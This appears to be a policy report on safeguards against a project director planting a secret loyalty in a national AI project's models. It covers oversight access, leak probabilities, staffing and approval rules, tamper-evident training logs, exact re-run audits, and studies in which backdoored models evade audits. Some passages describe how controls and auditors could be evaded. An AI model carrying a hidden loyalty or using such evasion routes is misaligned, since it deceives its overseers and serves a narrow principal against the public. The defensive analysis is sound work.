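A charter could create two access lists. The director would control the operational list, which covers the people who build and use the models. The oversight list would name offices instead of individuals, such as the inspector general, lawyers from more than one department, a judge and legislators from both parties, each with a technical adviser. Whoever held those offices would have access from the first day. The director could ask to remove someone for security reasons, but an outside body such as a court would have to agree, and a replacement would take over immediately. Any refusal to admit a reviewer would also go to that body automatically. When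 the White House turned down Ashcroft's request to admit his deputy, he had nobody outside the executive branch to appeal to.

At least some reviewers would need clearance for every compartment. They could then compare a restricted file with the behaviour of the model trained on it, which nobody in the earlier example could do. They should have read-only access to everything.

This would carry a risk, because a reviewer who can see the whole project is an ideal target for a foreign agency. The project could reduce that risk by having reviewers work in pairs at its own site, on computers from which they can't copy anything. A spy among them could still describe what they had seen, but would find it very hard to steal the weights or alter the model. Adding reviewers would also barely increase the number of people who know the secrets. In June 2002, adding Bybee, Thompson and the NSA's inspector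 general to STELLARWIND's access list would have lengthened it by less than 1%.

A U.S. president might reject such limits. Presidents have long claimed constitutional authority over access to classified information, and the Supreme Court gave that claim some support in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Congress could respond by making the project's funding depend on the reviewers' access, though the "no-year" funding that Harris and Harris recommend would weaken that leverage.

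## How many people would have to take part, and which staffing rules raise that number

A national project might have thousands of cleared staff, but most of them would have no chance to notice a secret loyalty. Suppose a project employs 5,000 people, and its director wants the next model to favour a minister. Perhaps five people would have to take part knowingly: the director, two who prepare the training examples, one who gets them into the training run, and one who explains away odd test results. Another 50 might be able to notice, because they assemble data, watch the training or test the finished model. The rest maintain the chips, guard the buildings or do unrelated research, so they would know nothing about the loyalty and could not expose it.

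These numbers are only illustrative, but STELLARWIND was similar. Its access list had hundreds of people on it, though for a long time only one was a lawyer in the responsible office. A larger workforce makes a loyalty harder to plant only if the extra people would have to take part or could notice it.

### A formula for how secrets fail

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. He assumed that each of N conspirators has the same small probability p of giving the secret away in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak would expose it.

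The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats leaks as random events that arrive at the rate φ, which makes the probability of exposure within t years

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

To estimate p, he took three exposed scandals, assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, and worked backwards. For PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme, he used 30,000 people and six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, he used 6,700 people and 25 years. Both cases give a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year. For the third, a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI's laboratory, he used 500 people and six years, which gives a rate 60 times higher.

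The table applies the formula to the five participants, the 50 possible witnesses and the whole staff of 5,000, as if everyone in each group knew the secret.

| Chance of exposure within five years | 5 people | 50 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate (4.09 in a million a year) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| High rate (2.45 in 10,000 a year) | 0.6% | 5.9% | 97% |

Five plotters would almost certainly keep their secret at either rate. For larger groups, the chance of exposure depends heavily on which rate is right. Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, but at the high rate the limit would be 42.

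Within days of the paper's publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that Grimes had used a formula for a constant leak rate in cases where the number of conspirators shrinks as they die. In some of his curves, the probability that a secret had already come out therefore fell over time, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced φt with the leak rate added up over the whole period. This doesn't affect the table, because the groups there stay the same size.

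The correction did not fix an inconsistency in φ. Grimes describes φ as the expected number of leaks in a year, which could be well above one for a large group, but he calculates it as the probability of at least one leak, which cannot exceed one. As a result, the formula never reaches a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years, however many people know. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used nearly the same leak rate but counted in weeks, and found that a plot involving about 887,000 drug-company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. The yearly version gives just over three years for the same plot.

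The simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) doesn't depend on the unit of time. Using it raises the 97% in the table to 99.8% and the 9.6% to 9.7%, and leaves the other figures unchanged. The formula is therefore accurate enough for small groups, and any serious error there must come from the leak rates.

### Why the low rate may mislead for a small group

Grimes got his low leak rate for PRISM by dividing the risk among the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. He wanted to show that huge hoaxes would fail even on assumptions that favoured the conspirators, so his rate is a poor basis for estimating how long a few plotters could keep quiet. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a leak rate 100 times higher, and five plotters would face a 1% chance of exposure over five years instead of 0.01%.

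But Grimes could only use secrets that came out, which biases his estimate upward. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also objects that three cases are too few and that none involves a group of ten or 20. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, concludes that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else. A secret loyalty that each model passes on to the next would fit that description well.

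None of the people who exposed the three cases was a conspirator, a point that the philosopher M Dentith noticed and Hagen (2022) develops in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. Edward Snowden found out about the NSA's surveillance and objected to it. Peter Buxtun learned about the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service, and Frederic Whitehurst reported misconduct at the FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in. The leak rates therefore reflect the behavior of people who come across a secret more than that of people who share the guilt. In the example of the minister, the 50 possible witnesses would probably matter more than the five participants.

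But witnesses don't always recognize wrongdoing, and managers sometimes ignore those who report it. The Tuskegee researchers described their work openly in medical journals for decades. Whitehurst's superiors ignored the hundreds of letters he wrote them between 1992 and 1997. Hagen adds that many secrets only have to last until the plotters have what they want. A director who needs three years to get loyal models into every ministry won't care much about the risk of exposure in year ten.

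The model also starts with a complete group, so it leaves out recruitment, which may be the most dangerous step for a plotter. If each person he approaches has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting him, his risk of being reported is 10% if he approaches one person, 34% if he approaches four and 65% if he approaches ten. The 10% is invented, and a sensible plotter would start with his most devoted staff, but a staffing rule could raise his risk by forcing him to ask people he wouldn't have chosen.

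### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is a close historical parallel to a secretly loyal model because its products secretly served someone other than the governments that bought them. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, owned the company jointly from June 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from June 1994. For years before the joint ownership began, US codebreakers had relied on an unwritten understanding with the founder, Boris Hagelin.

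The agencies rigged the machines so they could read the messages. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* reports that more than 120 countries bought from the company. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring note that only a select few people knew who owned the company, and that its own employees did not.

Some of the engineers noticed anyway, *The Washington Post* reported in February 2020 after obtaining an internal CIA history. Peter Frutiger worked out that the company was cooperating with intelligence services, and apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines on his own initiative. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the chief executive, who knew the secret, dismissed Frutiger. Mengia Caflisch, who joined the following year, became suspicious of the algorithms and designed a much stronger one. The factory had built 50 machines with it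 before managers found out. The managers went back to the rigged design and sold the 50 machines to banks.

The secret did begin to leak. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He knew nothing about the rigging. After his release the company dismissed him, and he took his questions to the press. In December 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* described how the NSA had rigged the machines. Many governments kept buying them, and the operation continued until 2018.

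The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the weakness since 1993 and used it itself. GPDel (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that the service's director hadn't heard about this from his predecessor, and that the service was still playing the case down in 2019. Ministers learned of it only in autumn 2019, according to Swissinfo.

If 50 people had known the secret at any one time, Grimes's high rate would give a 44% chance of exposure over those 48 years, and the low rate 1%. The case doesn't show which rate is more accurate, because the secret came out more than once without ending the operation. The employees who became suspicious were those who understood the algorithms, and the managers who knew the secret could dismiss them or reverse their work. Engineers in a national project would be in the same position if the director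 controlled their jobs.

### The Manhattan Project

The US project to build the atomic bomb, usually cited as proof that a huge workforce can keep a secret, employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. Most worked in factories whose product they couldn't identify, and wartime censors asked newspapers not to write about atomic energy. The public learned what the workers had been doing only when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. If all 130,000 had known, even Grimes's low rate would give a 71% chance of a leak within three years.

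Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory who understood the work, gave Soviet intelligence details of the atomic bomb's design, and Fuchs didn't confess until 1950. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project in late 1944 because Germany no longer seemed likely to build a bomb, and didn't tell his colleagues why. So at least three people with detailed knowledge acted on their objections or sympathies, but none of them told the American public at the time.

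A foreign spy who discovered a secret loyalty might likewise tell only his own government, which could then blackmail the director or try to redirect the loyalty to itself. But in one respect, a secret loyalty would be harder to hide than the work at Los Alamos. The staff there were keeping a secret together, and most of them believed in the work, whereas a director who planted a loyalty would have to hide it from his own experts, many of whom would be horrified.

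### What happens when AI agents do the work

The estimate of five participants and 50 possible witnesses assumes people do most of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

These agents do many of the jobs in which a person might come across tampering. They write research code, generate and filter training data, supply the rewards in post-training, create tests and summarize the results. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates no more than one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions for review. Companies also acknowledge that their teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

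Suppose that AI agents replace four of the five participants and 45 of the 50 possible witnesses. The director no longer has to recruit anyone, so the 34% risk from approaching four people disappears. If each witness has a 2% chance of noticing the loyalty and reporting it, the chance that at least one does falls from 64% to about 10%. The project may still have 5,000 employees, so an outsider might see no change.

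People still have to approve large training runs and releases, but Pistillo and colleagues note that this authority belongs to chief executives, chief scientists, senior safety officers and committees. Their approval is weak protection against a secret loyalty, because some of these people are the most likely plotters and the others may approve a release without looking at the training data.

Staffing rules would have to withstand strong pressure for speed. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so every additional human check will look like wasted time. An exception for urgent work would be easy to justify and could soon cover most work.

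### Dividing the work and requiring approval

In a fully automated project with no staffing rules, a director could plant a loyalty without any human help. Under separation of duties, one team would prepare the data, another would run the training, and a third would test the model, and nobody could give orders to the AI agents of more than one team. The director would then need a willing person in the data team, probably another in the training team, and a third in the testing team unless he was confident that the model would pass its tests. The rule should restrict write access but not read access, so that it doesn't create new silos.

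Dividing the work among three separately led teams would add handovers and make it harder for one engineer to trace a fault through the whole system. The delay would matter little in a weeks-long training run, but it could severely disrupt small, hour-long experiments. A project could therefore apply the rule only to models that it might release or use to build other models. It would also need to stop people from later moving an exempt model into general use. The director's easiest way around the rule would be to put one loyal deputy in charge of all three teams, perhaps as a temporary measure during a staff shortage. The charter could prevent this by having different authorities appoint the three heads.

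Harris and Harris left open how many people should approve a major decision, but the number matters less than who picks them. If a change to the training data needs two signatures and the director can choose who signs, he needs two accomplices. If the project instead draws the two signers at random from a pool of ten, he needs eight accomplices in the pool for a better than even chance that both signers are accomplices. He could keep resubmitting the change until that happened, but each failed attempt would show it to someone who might object.

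People couldn't approve everything 30,000 agents do, but they could approve the list of data sources for a major training run, changes to the model's specification or rewards, and the choice of the checkpoint everyone will use. That might add a few days to each major run, provided the approvers had time to read what they signed. A director would probably get around the approval rule by using emergency exemptions or splitting a large change into pieces too small to need approval. Emergency changes could expire after two days unless the normal approvers confirmed them, and the approvers could review the total effect of small changes before each release.

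### Giving each stage a human owner

A project could make one person responsible for each stage and require that person to explain what the agents had done before the work moved on. With separate owners for pre-training data, pre-training, post-training, evaluation and deployment, a plotter might need to corrupt or deceive up to five people. Some of these owners would probably also be team heads or approvers, so the numbers for different rules can't simply be added together.

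This rule could slow the project the most, because work could go no faster than the owners could understand it. The owners could examine samples and ask agents built by another company to explain the rest, but a sample might easily miss a few hundred training examples. A director could also get around the rule without abolishing it, by giving each owner so much work that signing became a formality or by appointing people who never ask questions. To make this harder, the charter could limit how much work one owner may sign for, and an outside examiner could occasionally ask an owner to explain a decision without help.

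### AI agents that refuse or report

Forethought recommends that the AI systems used in research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. If the refusals were reliable, the director would again have to recruit human engineers, about four of them as in the original example. The AI systems could also report the request, ideally to someone outside the director's control.

For this count, though, the 30,000 agents are closer to one employee than to 30,000 independent witnesses, because copies of the same model tend to share the same weaknesses. An argument that persuades one may persuade them all. Using agents from two developers would help, provided that the same person couldn't retrain both.

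These refusals would slow the project only slightly, apart from false alarms and refusals of legitimate work. Safety researchers sometimes need to build a disloyal model to test their audits, so the agents would need a trustworthy way to recognize that such work was approved. A director might exploit this by calling his own order a safety test. More simply, he could use a version of the agents without the refusals, such as an earlier checkpoint. Forethought therefore also wants security that stops even senior executives from gaining unauthorized access to models without guardrails. If the agents were already secretly loyal to the director, they might carry out his improper orders while refusing everyone else's.

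### Appointment and removal

Without rules about hiring and firing, the other staffing rules may not last, though these rules don't themselves raise the number of people who would have to take part. If a director can dismiss anyone who refuses, and three in ten qualified candidates would go along with him, he would have to try three or four people on average to fill a post with someone willing. The dismissals might look suspicious, but he could spread them over a year and blame poor performance.

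The charter could give team heads, approvers and stage owners fixed terms, and let the director remove them only for stated reasons and with the consent of an outside body. Disputed removals would then take weeks, which is a problem if the person is incompetent or a suspected spy. The charter could therefore let the director immediately suspend someone's right to make changes. The outside body would decide the case within 30 days, and a deputy whom the director hadn't chosen would do the job in the meantime.

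A director could still leave posts empty, fill them with acting appointees or move the sensitive work to a new unit that the rules don't mention. The charter should therefore tie the protections to the work itself, so that no major training run could proceed while a required post was vacant. Legal protection may be weaker against a president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't stop the President from dismissing the single head of a powerful agency at will. Protecting more junior staff from the project's director would be easier to defend in court.

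### Staff on loan from several bodies

Some approvers and owners could be on loan from other institutions, such as national laboratories, the standards institute, the armed forces and the legislature's audit office. Each would keep a permanent job at their home institution, which would decide their pay and promotion. If a change needed approval from staff from three institutions, a plotter would need three accomplices and couldn't get them all by putting pressure on one manager.

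Requiring approvers from several agencies would work better against a director than against a president. A president who controls the laboratories, the standards institute and the armed forces could press all of their staff at once, so at least one approver would have to come from outside the executive branch. If that person's signature were essential, the president would need help from someone the president couldn't order to sign.

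Seconded staff would need clearances, which can take months, and many would know less about frontier training than the people they were checking. The project would have to train the seconded staff before its first major run, because a loyalty planted before they arrived might already be spreading to later models. Adding these staff would also give foreign agencies more people to recruit.

A director could deny engineers on temporary postings access to sensitive compartments, or give them harmless work. He might also win them over by promising them a much better-paid permanent job at the project. A two-year ban on hiring them would remove that temptation, though it might also discourage good engineers from accepting the posting.

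## Tamper-evident records of training data, code and checkpoints

Requiring several institutions to approve a change to the training data achieves little if nobody can later check what they approved, or whether the project trained on something else. A national project would therefore need a tamper-evident log, a record in which people can detect any later change. Web engineers have already built tools for this to solve a similar problem.

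A browser checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website, but the companies that issue certificates sometimes issue them to the wrong people. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes public logs that let anyone look for wrongly issued certificates, and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

### Hashes, trees and witnesses

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to reconstruct an unknown file from its hash. Someone who wrote down a file's hash last year can therefore tell whether today's file is the same, even without a copy of the original.

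A large project would have millions of files, so it would combine their hashes in a hash tree. Suppose there are only four files, A, B, C and D. The project hashes each file, then hashes the hashes of A and B together and those of C and D together, and finally hashes the two results together. The final hash, called the root, depends on every byte of all four files. A week later, someone replaces C with a version that contains examples favouring a minister. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

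| Hash of | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| B | 09fa | 09fa |
| C | d482 | **31b7** |
| D | 5e60 | 5e60 |
| A and B together | a93c | a93c |
| C and D together | 18d5 | **f20e** |
| Root | 6b47 | **c8a1** |

Anyone who kept the old root and asks for all four files will notice the swap, because the files now produce the root c8a1 instead of 6b47. Someone who checks only A may not notice. To prove that A belongs to the logged set, the project supplies the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D, which the checker uses to rebuild the root. The project can supply the old combined hash, 18d5, so A will pass and the swap will be detected only when someone checks C itself. These proofs stay short as the collection grows, and a proof for one file in a million needs about 20 hashes.

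To turn the tree into an append-only log, the operator keeps adding entries and regularly signs the latest root. If the project adds a fifth file, E, it combines the old root, 6b47, with E's hash and hashes the result to get the new root. Someone who kept 6b47 needs only E's hash to confirm that the first four files haven't changed. If the project had replaced C, it couldn't supply a hash that combines with 6b47 to produce its new root.

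The operator could still cheat by showing auditors one log and everyone else another, each of which looks consistent by itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The usual remedy is to appoint outside witnesses, who receive each new root, check that it extends the last one they saw, and sign it. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but several are needed to rule out a second version. If there are five witnesses and a valid root needs four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions for the operator to pass off both as valid.

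Witnesses learn very little about what they are signing. In the example in the *tlog cosignature* specification, the signed statement contains the log's name, the number of entries and the root. A court registry or a university without a security clearance could therefore act as a witness for a classified project. But because witnesses don't look at the entries, they would sign even if one of the logged files were poisoned.

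Witnessing already works on a modest scale. Transparency.dev reports that 15 custodians hold dedicated witness devices, though a single team runs the network. Because the custodians all depend on that team's hardware and software, they are less independent than 15 separate operators would be. A government project should avoid relying on one team in this way.

### What a government project would have to record

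A useful record would let investigators reconstruct how a model was made, starting from its initial random weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging where data came from, how staff transformed it and who approved each deployment. The list below extends their recommendations to the whole project.

| Record | What the project would log | What investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The hash, source and filtering history of each shard (a block of data), and its place in the training order | Whether and when the model trained on a particular file |
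| Synthetic data | The model that wrote each sample, and the instructions it received | Whether a suspect model influenced its successors |
| Code and configuration | Every code commit (a saved change), software version and training setting | Whether someone altered the training process |
| Random seeds | The numbers that fix the starting weights and other random choices | Whether a repeat of the run gives the same result |
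| Checkpoints | The hash of the weights and of the training algorithm's internal state | Where an unexplained change entered the model |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The starting checkpoint, examples, tasks, model outputs, rewards and grading instructions | What the model learned to do after pre-training |
| Approvals | The names of the approvers, the hashes of what they saw, and any exceptions | Who is responsible for a change |
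| Deployed models | The hash of the weights and system prompt, and any compression or conversion | Whether a ministry is running the approved model |

A project needs to record which model generated each piece of synthetic data, because a model trained on another model's text can pick up its dispositions even when the text looks unrelated to them. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only between models that share the same base model, but a project will often train a model on text from others with the same base.

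The amount of storage depends mainly on how often the project saves the model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters, or weights, trained for 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text. A complete checkpoint takes 10 bytes per parameter, two for the weight and eight for the two running averages that the training algorithm uses. The table compares OPEN-1B with an invented frontier run of 2 trillion parameters, 50 trillion tokens and 100,000 steps, at an assumed four bytes per token for both.

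| What the project keeps | OPEN-1B | Invented frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| All training text, as tokens | 1.6 terabytes | 200 terabytes |
| A complete checkpoint every 100 steps | 13 terabytes | 20,000 terabytes |
| A complete checkpoint at every step | 1,300 terabytes | 2 million terabytes |
| One 32-byte hash per step | 2.6 megabytes | 3.2 megabytes |

Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving everything at each step would create major storage bottlenecks (see the third row). But at an assumed price of $100 a terabyte, storing one copy of the frontier run's training text and every hundredth checkpoint would cost about $2 million, which is little for a national project. Reinforcement learning transcripts and discarded data would add to this, perhaps substantially.

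Only the hashes need to leave the site, so witnesses could protect the record without receiving any classified data. The project would have to keep the original files on site, since investigators can't recover a deleted file from its hash. An outsider could work out a short entry, such as an approver's name, by hashing guesses until one matches, so the project should add a long random number to such entries before hashing them.

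### Matching the record to the model

The hash of a model's weights is its fingerprint. A ministry can regularly hash the model on its servers and compare the result with the logged hash of the approved version. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally make this check through a hardware-enforced channel, since corrupted software could simply report the expected hash. The check is much harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

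A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the logged data produced the model. A director could train on the logged data plus one unlogged file, then log the resulting checkpoint as usual. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "proof of training data" to address this problem. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether the data and code produced those checkpoints.

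Their method has four parts:

1. The developer hashes every item of data and uses the hashes to calculate a random seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a harmless dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The verifier looks for short-term memorization. A model tends to do unusually well on text it has just seen, so each checkpoint should fit the data immediately before it especially well.
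3. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for suspicious jumps.
4. The verifier re-runs some segments of the training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The new tests in the first two parts take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model, they exposed fake checkpoints and missing data. They couldn't detect data that the developer had secretly added, because the verifier can't test for memorization of a file it doesn't know about. Measuring the jumps and re-running the suspicious segments caught such additions, even when the extra data was only 5% of a segment.

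A secret loyalty might need far less data than that. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet catch small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the data in advance.

### Repeating the calculation exactly

The method misses small changes partly because an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even a "perfectly correct computation" may not match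 bit for bit. An auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker can try to keep malicious changes small enough to be accepted too.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed this problem for OPEN-1B by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can repeat one of its training steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result as the original 48 chips. Each step has its own hash, and the whole run leads to a single final hash. When engineering faults forced the team to restart from earlier checkpoints, they confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

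Training that could be repeated exactly on different kinds of hardware cost about five times as much as training with optimized software. Hashing took about six of the 28 seconds in a typical step. Few governments would accept this overhead for a frontier model in a race with China.

A project can reduce this overhead by giving its auditors the same chips and software that it uses for training. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) took this approach when fine-tuning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, making training repeatable and recording it added 13% to 50% to the running time, depending on the length of the texts.

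In their system, the developer seals the record before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat. In one test they planted two false reports and a skipped update in a 100-step run. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked and then caught one of the false reports. For a run of N steps with k bad ones, the chance that a random sample of s steps includes at least one bad step is

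1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. The table applies the formula to a run of 200 steps.

| Steps the auditor checks | 1 bad step | 5 bad steps | 10 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 50 | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

The first column is the most worrying for secret loyalties. During most of OPEN-1B's training, each step used 1,152 passages of text, so a few hundred malicious examples could fit into a single step. An auditor who repeated half the run would have only a 50% chance of finding them. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing on steps with unusual statistics. This made the audit faster when someone had changed the learning rate, but 38% slower when someone had skipped updates. A director could also falsify the statistics to steer auditors away from the malicious step.

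It would be better for auditors to repeat every step of the stages that need less compute, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, and only a sample of the pre-training steps. They could also keep drawing new samples while the model was in use. If they checked a different 5% of the steps every three months, they would have a 20% chance of reaching any particular step within a year. Neither OPEN-1B nor *ReplayAudit* tested reinforcement learning, so whether that stage can be repeated exactly still needs to be shown.

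### Cryptographic proofs of training

In principle, a developer could avoid re-runs by supplying a mathematical proof that it had trained the model as recorded. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor could check this quickly without seeing the data or the weights, but producing the proof is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B needed would take more than two years, even for a network less than a hundredth of OPEN-1B's size.

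Proofs are more practical when developers train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the adapter's size, and a final proof that a laptop can check in about a fifth of a second. A project could use this for small updates, but the proofs would not cover the underlying model's training.

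In a method by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a finished model's weights without revealing them, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well those weights perform on them. Liang and colleagues estimate that the main calculations for a model with 13 billion parameters would take 131 seconds to prove. This method would stop a director from testing one model and deploying another, provided that the ministry also checked the deployed model's fingerprint. It wouldn't show how the developer trained the model, and a secretly loyal model could still give good answers to the test.

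For now, exact re-runs are the most promising way to check a national project's training records. They require the auditor to see the data and weights, but Choi and colleagues suggest giving this access on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust and disclosing only hashes outside it.

### Davidson's three plans

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, compares three levels of defence against secret loyalties.

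| Defence | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against someone swapping a deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof tracking of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were still at Plan C. An attacker at a Plan C company might not need to corrupt the main training run, since it could be easier to swap an audited model for an unaudited one. Plan B would prevent that swap, but Davidson expects it to eventually be insufficient and would use it only while a company builds Plan A.

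He thinks Plan A gives defenders a strong advantage because they can filter out malicious data before training, or save everything and use it to guide audits of the finished model. Although he considers Plan A the best long-term answer, he would currently put 55% of research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A, because companies may not have Plan A ready if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

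Davidson suggests that even Plan A might fail, because an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to produce data that looks innocent but instils a loyalty. He would therefore allow data created during the run only if the company had tracked and vetted its origin. Like Banerjee and Aarne, he suggests keeping the details of the data filters secret.

The note considers outside hackers, insiders and misaligned AI systems as attackers, but doesn't discuss a director who runs the tracking system. In a national project, Plan A would also require that the people who control the training don't control the records.

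### False entries and missing ones

A log can show that nobody has altered an entry since the project made it, but the entry may still describe harmful data. Xia and colleagues say their system isn't meant to catch harmful data that the developer has properly recorded, and Donaghy and colleagues say that repeating the training doesn't remove a model's biases. Someone still has to inspect the data, and that person may not recognize a loyalty in it.

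A log entry may also be false when it is made. If the director's staff run the logging equipment, they can log the hash of a clean file and train on a different one. The witnesses will still sign the new root because the log looks consistent. The project could also train a model without logging anything, or delete an embarrassing file and leave only its hash. Each of these requires a different safeguard.

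| What the controllers might do | Arrangement that would expose or prevent it |
|---|---|
| Replace a file they have already logged | Outside witnesses keep every past root |
| Show auditors a different version of the log | Each root needs signatures from most of the witnesses |
| Log one file and train on another | Auditors repeat steps on their own hardware |
| Train a model without logging it | Government servers refuse any model without a complete logged history |
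| Delete the original data | Another institution keeps a second full copy |
| Hold back entries until they have prepared a false version | The project must log data before using it, and publish a root at fixed times |

The rule for government servers is especially important because it exposes missing records. Every deployed model would need an unbroken chain of records from its random starting weights to its final fingerprint. The designers of Certificate Transparency similarly want browsers to eventually refuse certificates that don't appear in a log. The rule must also apply to models the project uses internally to write code or training data, because otherwise an unlogged model could corrupt a logged one.

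An audit office could own the equipment that hashes each file on its way to the training chips, and the project's administrators would have no password for it. Some chips can also sign a statement about the software they are running, a feature called attestation. These measures would make false entries harder to make, but auditors would still need to do their own re-runs. *OVIG* (2026) calls attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary", because attackers may get around the hardware's protections.

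The second copy of the data and checkpoints should be kept at a separate secure site, on write-once storage. Staff from the legislature's audit office could run the site, so that a president couldn't order both custodians to destroy their copies. A second site would give foreign spies another target, so it would need the same protection as the project. Encrypting the files and giving the key to a third institution would reduce the risk. The witnesses hold only hashes, so they could be much more varied, and some might be abroad.

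The auditors should choose which steps to repeat only after the project has sealed the record. Xia and colleagues propose deriving the choice from a public source of random numbers and the log's root, so that neither side can predict or influence it. The charter would have to specify in advance which random number to use. Otherwise the director could keep resealing the record until the choice missed the bad step.

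Mismatches will occur even without tampering, because disks fail, engineers restart runs and software updates change how chips round numbers. If the project's own staff can dismiss these mismatches, real tampering could go unnoticed among them. The charter could require the outside custodian to investigate and resolve each mismatch, and block deployment of the affected model until then.

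## What auditors must be given to find a hidden loyalty

Trustworthy records help only if someone examines the model and the data behind it, and their chance of finding a secret loyalty depends on what they can see. Researchers have begun to measure this by hiding objectives in models and challenging auditors to find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model whose hidden aim was to exploit flaws in its own grading. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four found it. It also notes that black-box access was not enough in another exercise, which used models that deliberately did badly on tests.

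Neither kind of model was loyal to anyone. The experiment closest to the danger in a national project is still *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, whose models served a politician. If a user held extreme views that suited the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

### Auditors who could only query the model

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors five fixed techniques. The auditors could question the model directly, write the start of its answer, write the start of its private notes, have it continue raw text outside the chat format, or have it write the user's side of the conversation. Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers for each technique and model, and varied how much the auditors knew in advance.

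| What the auditors knew | Best result from any technique at any model size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and what activates this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and who the principal is | 17% |

The 17% is five out of 30 answers from direct questioning of the middle-sized model. Even when auditors had the politician's name, eight of the 15 combinations of technique and model size found nothing. But the name helped more than the activating condition, which didn't help at all by itself.

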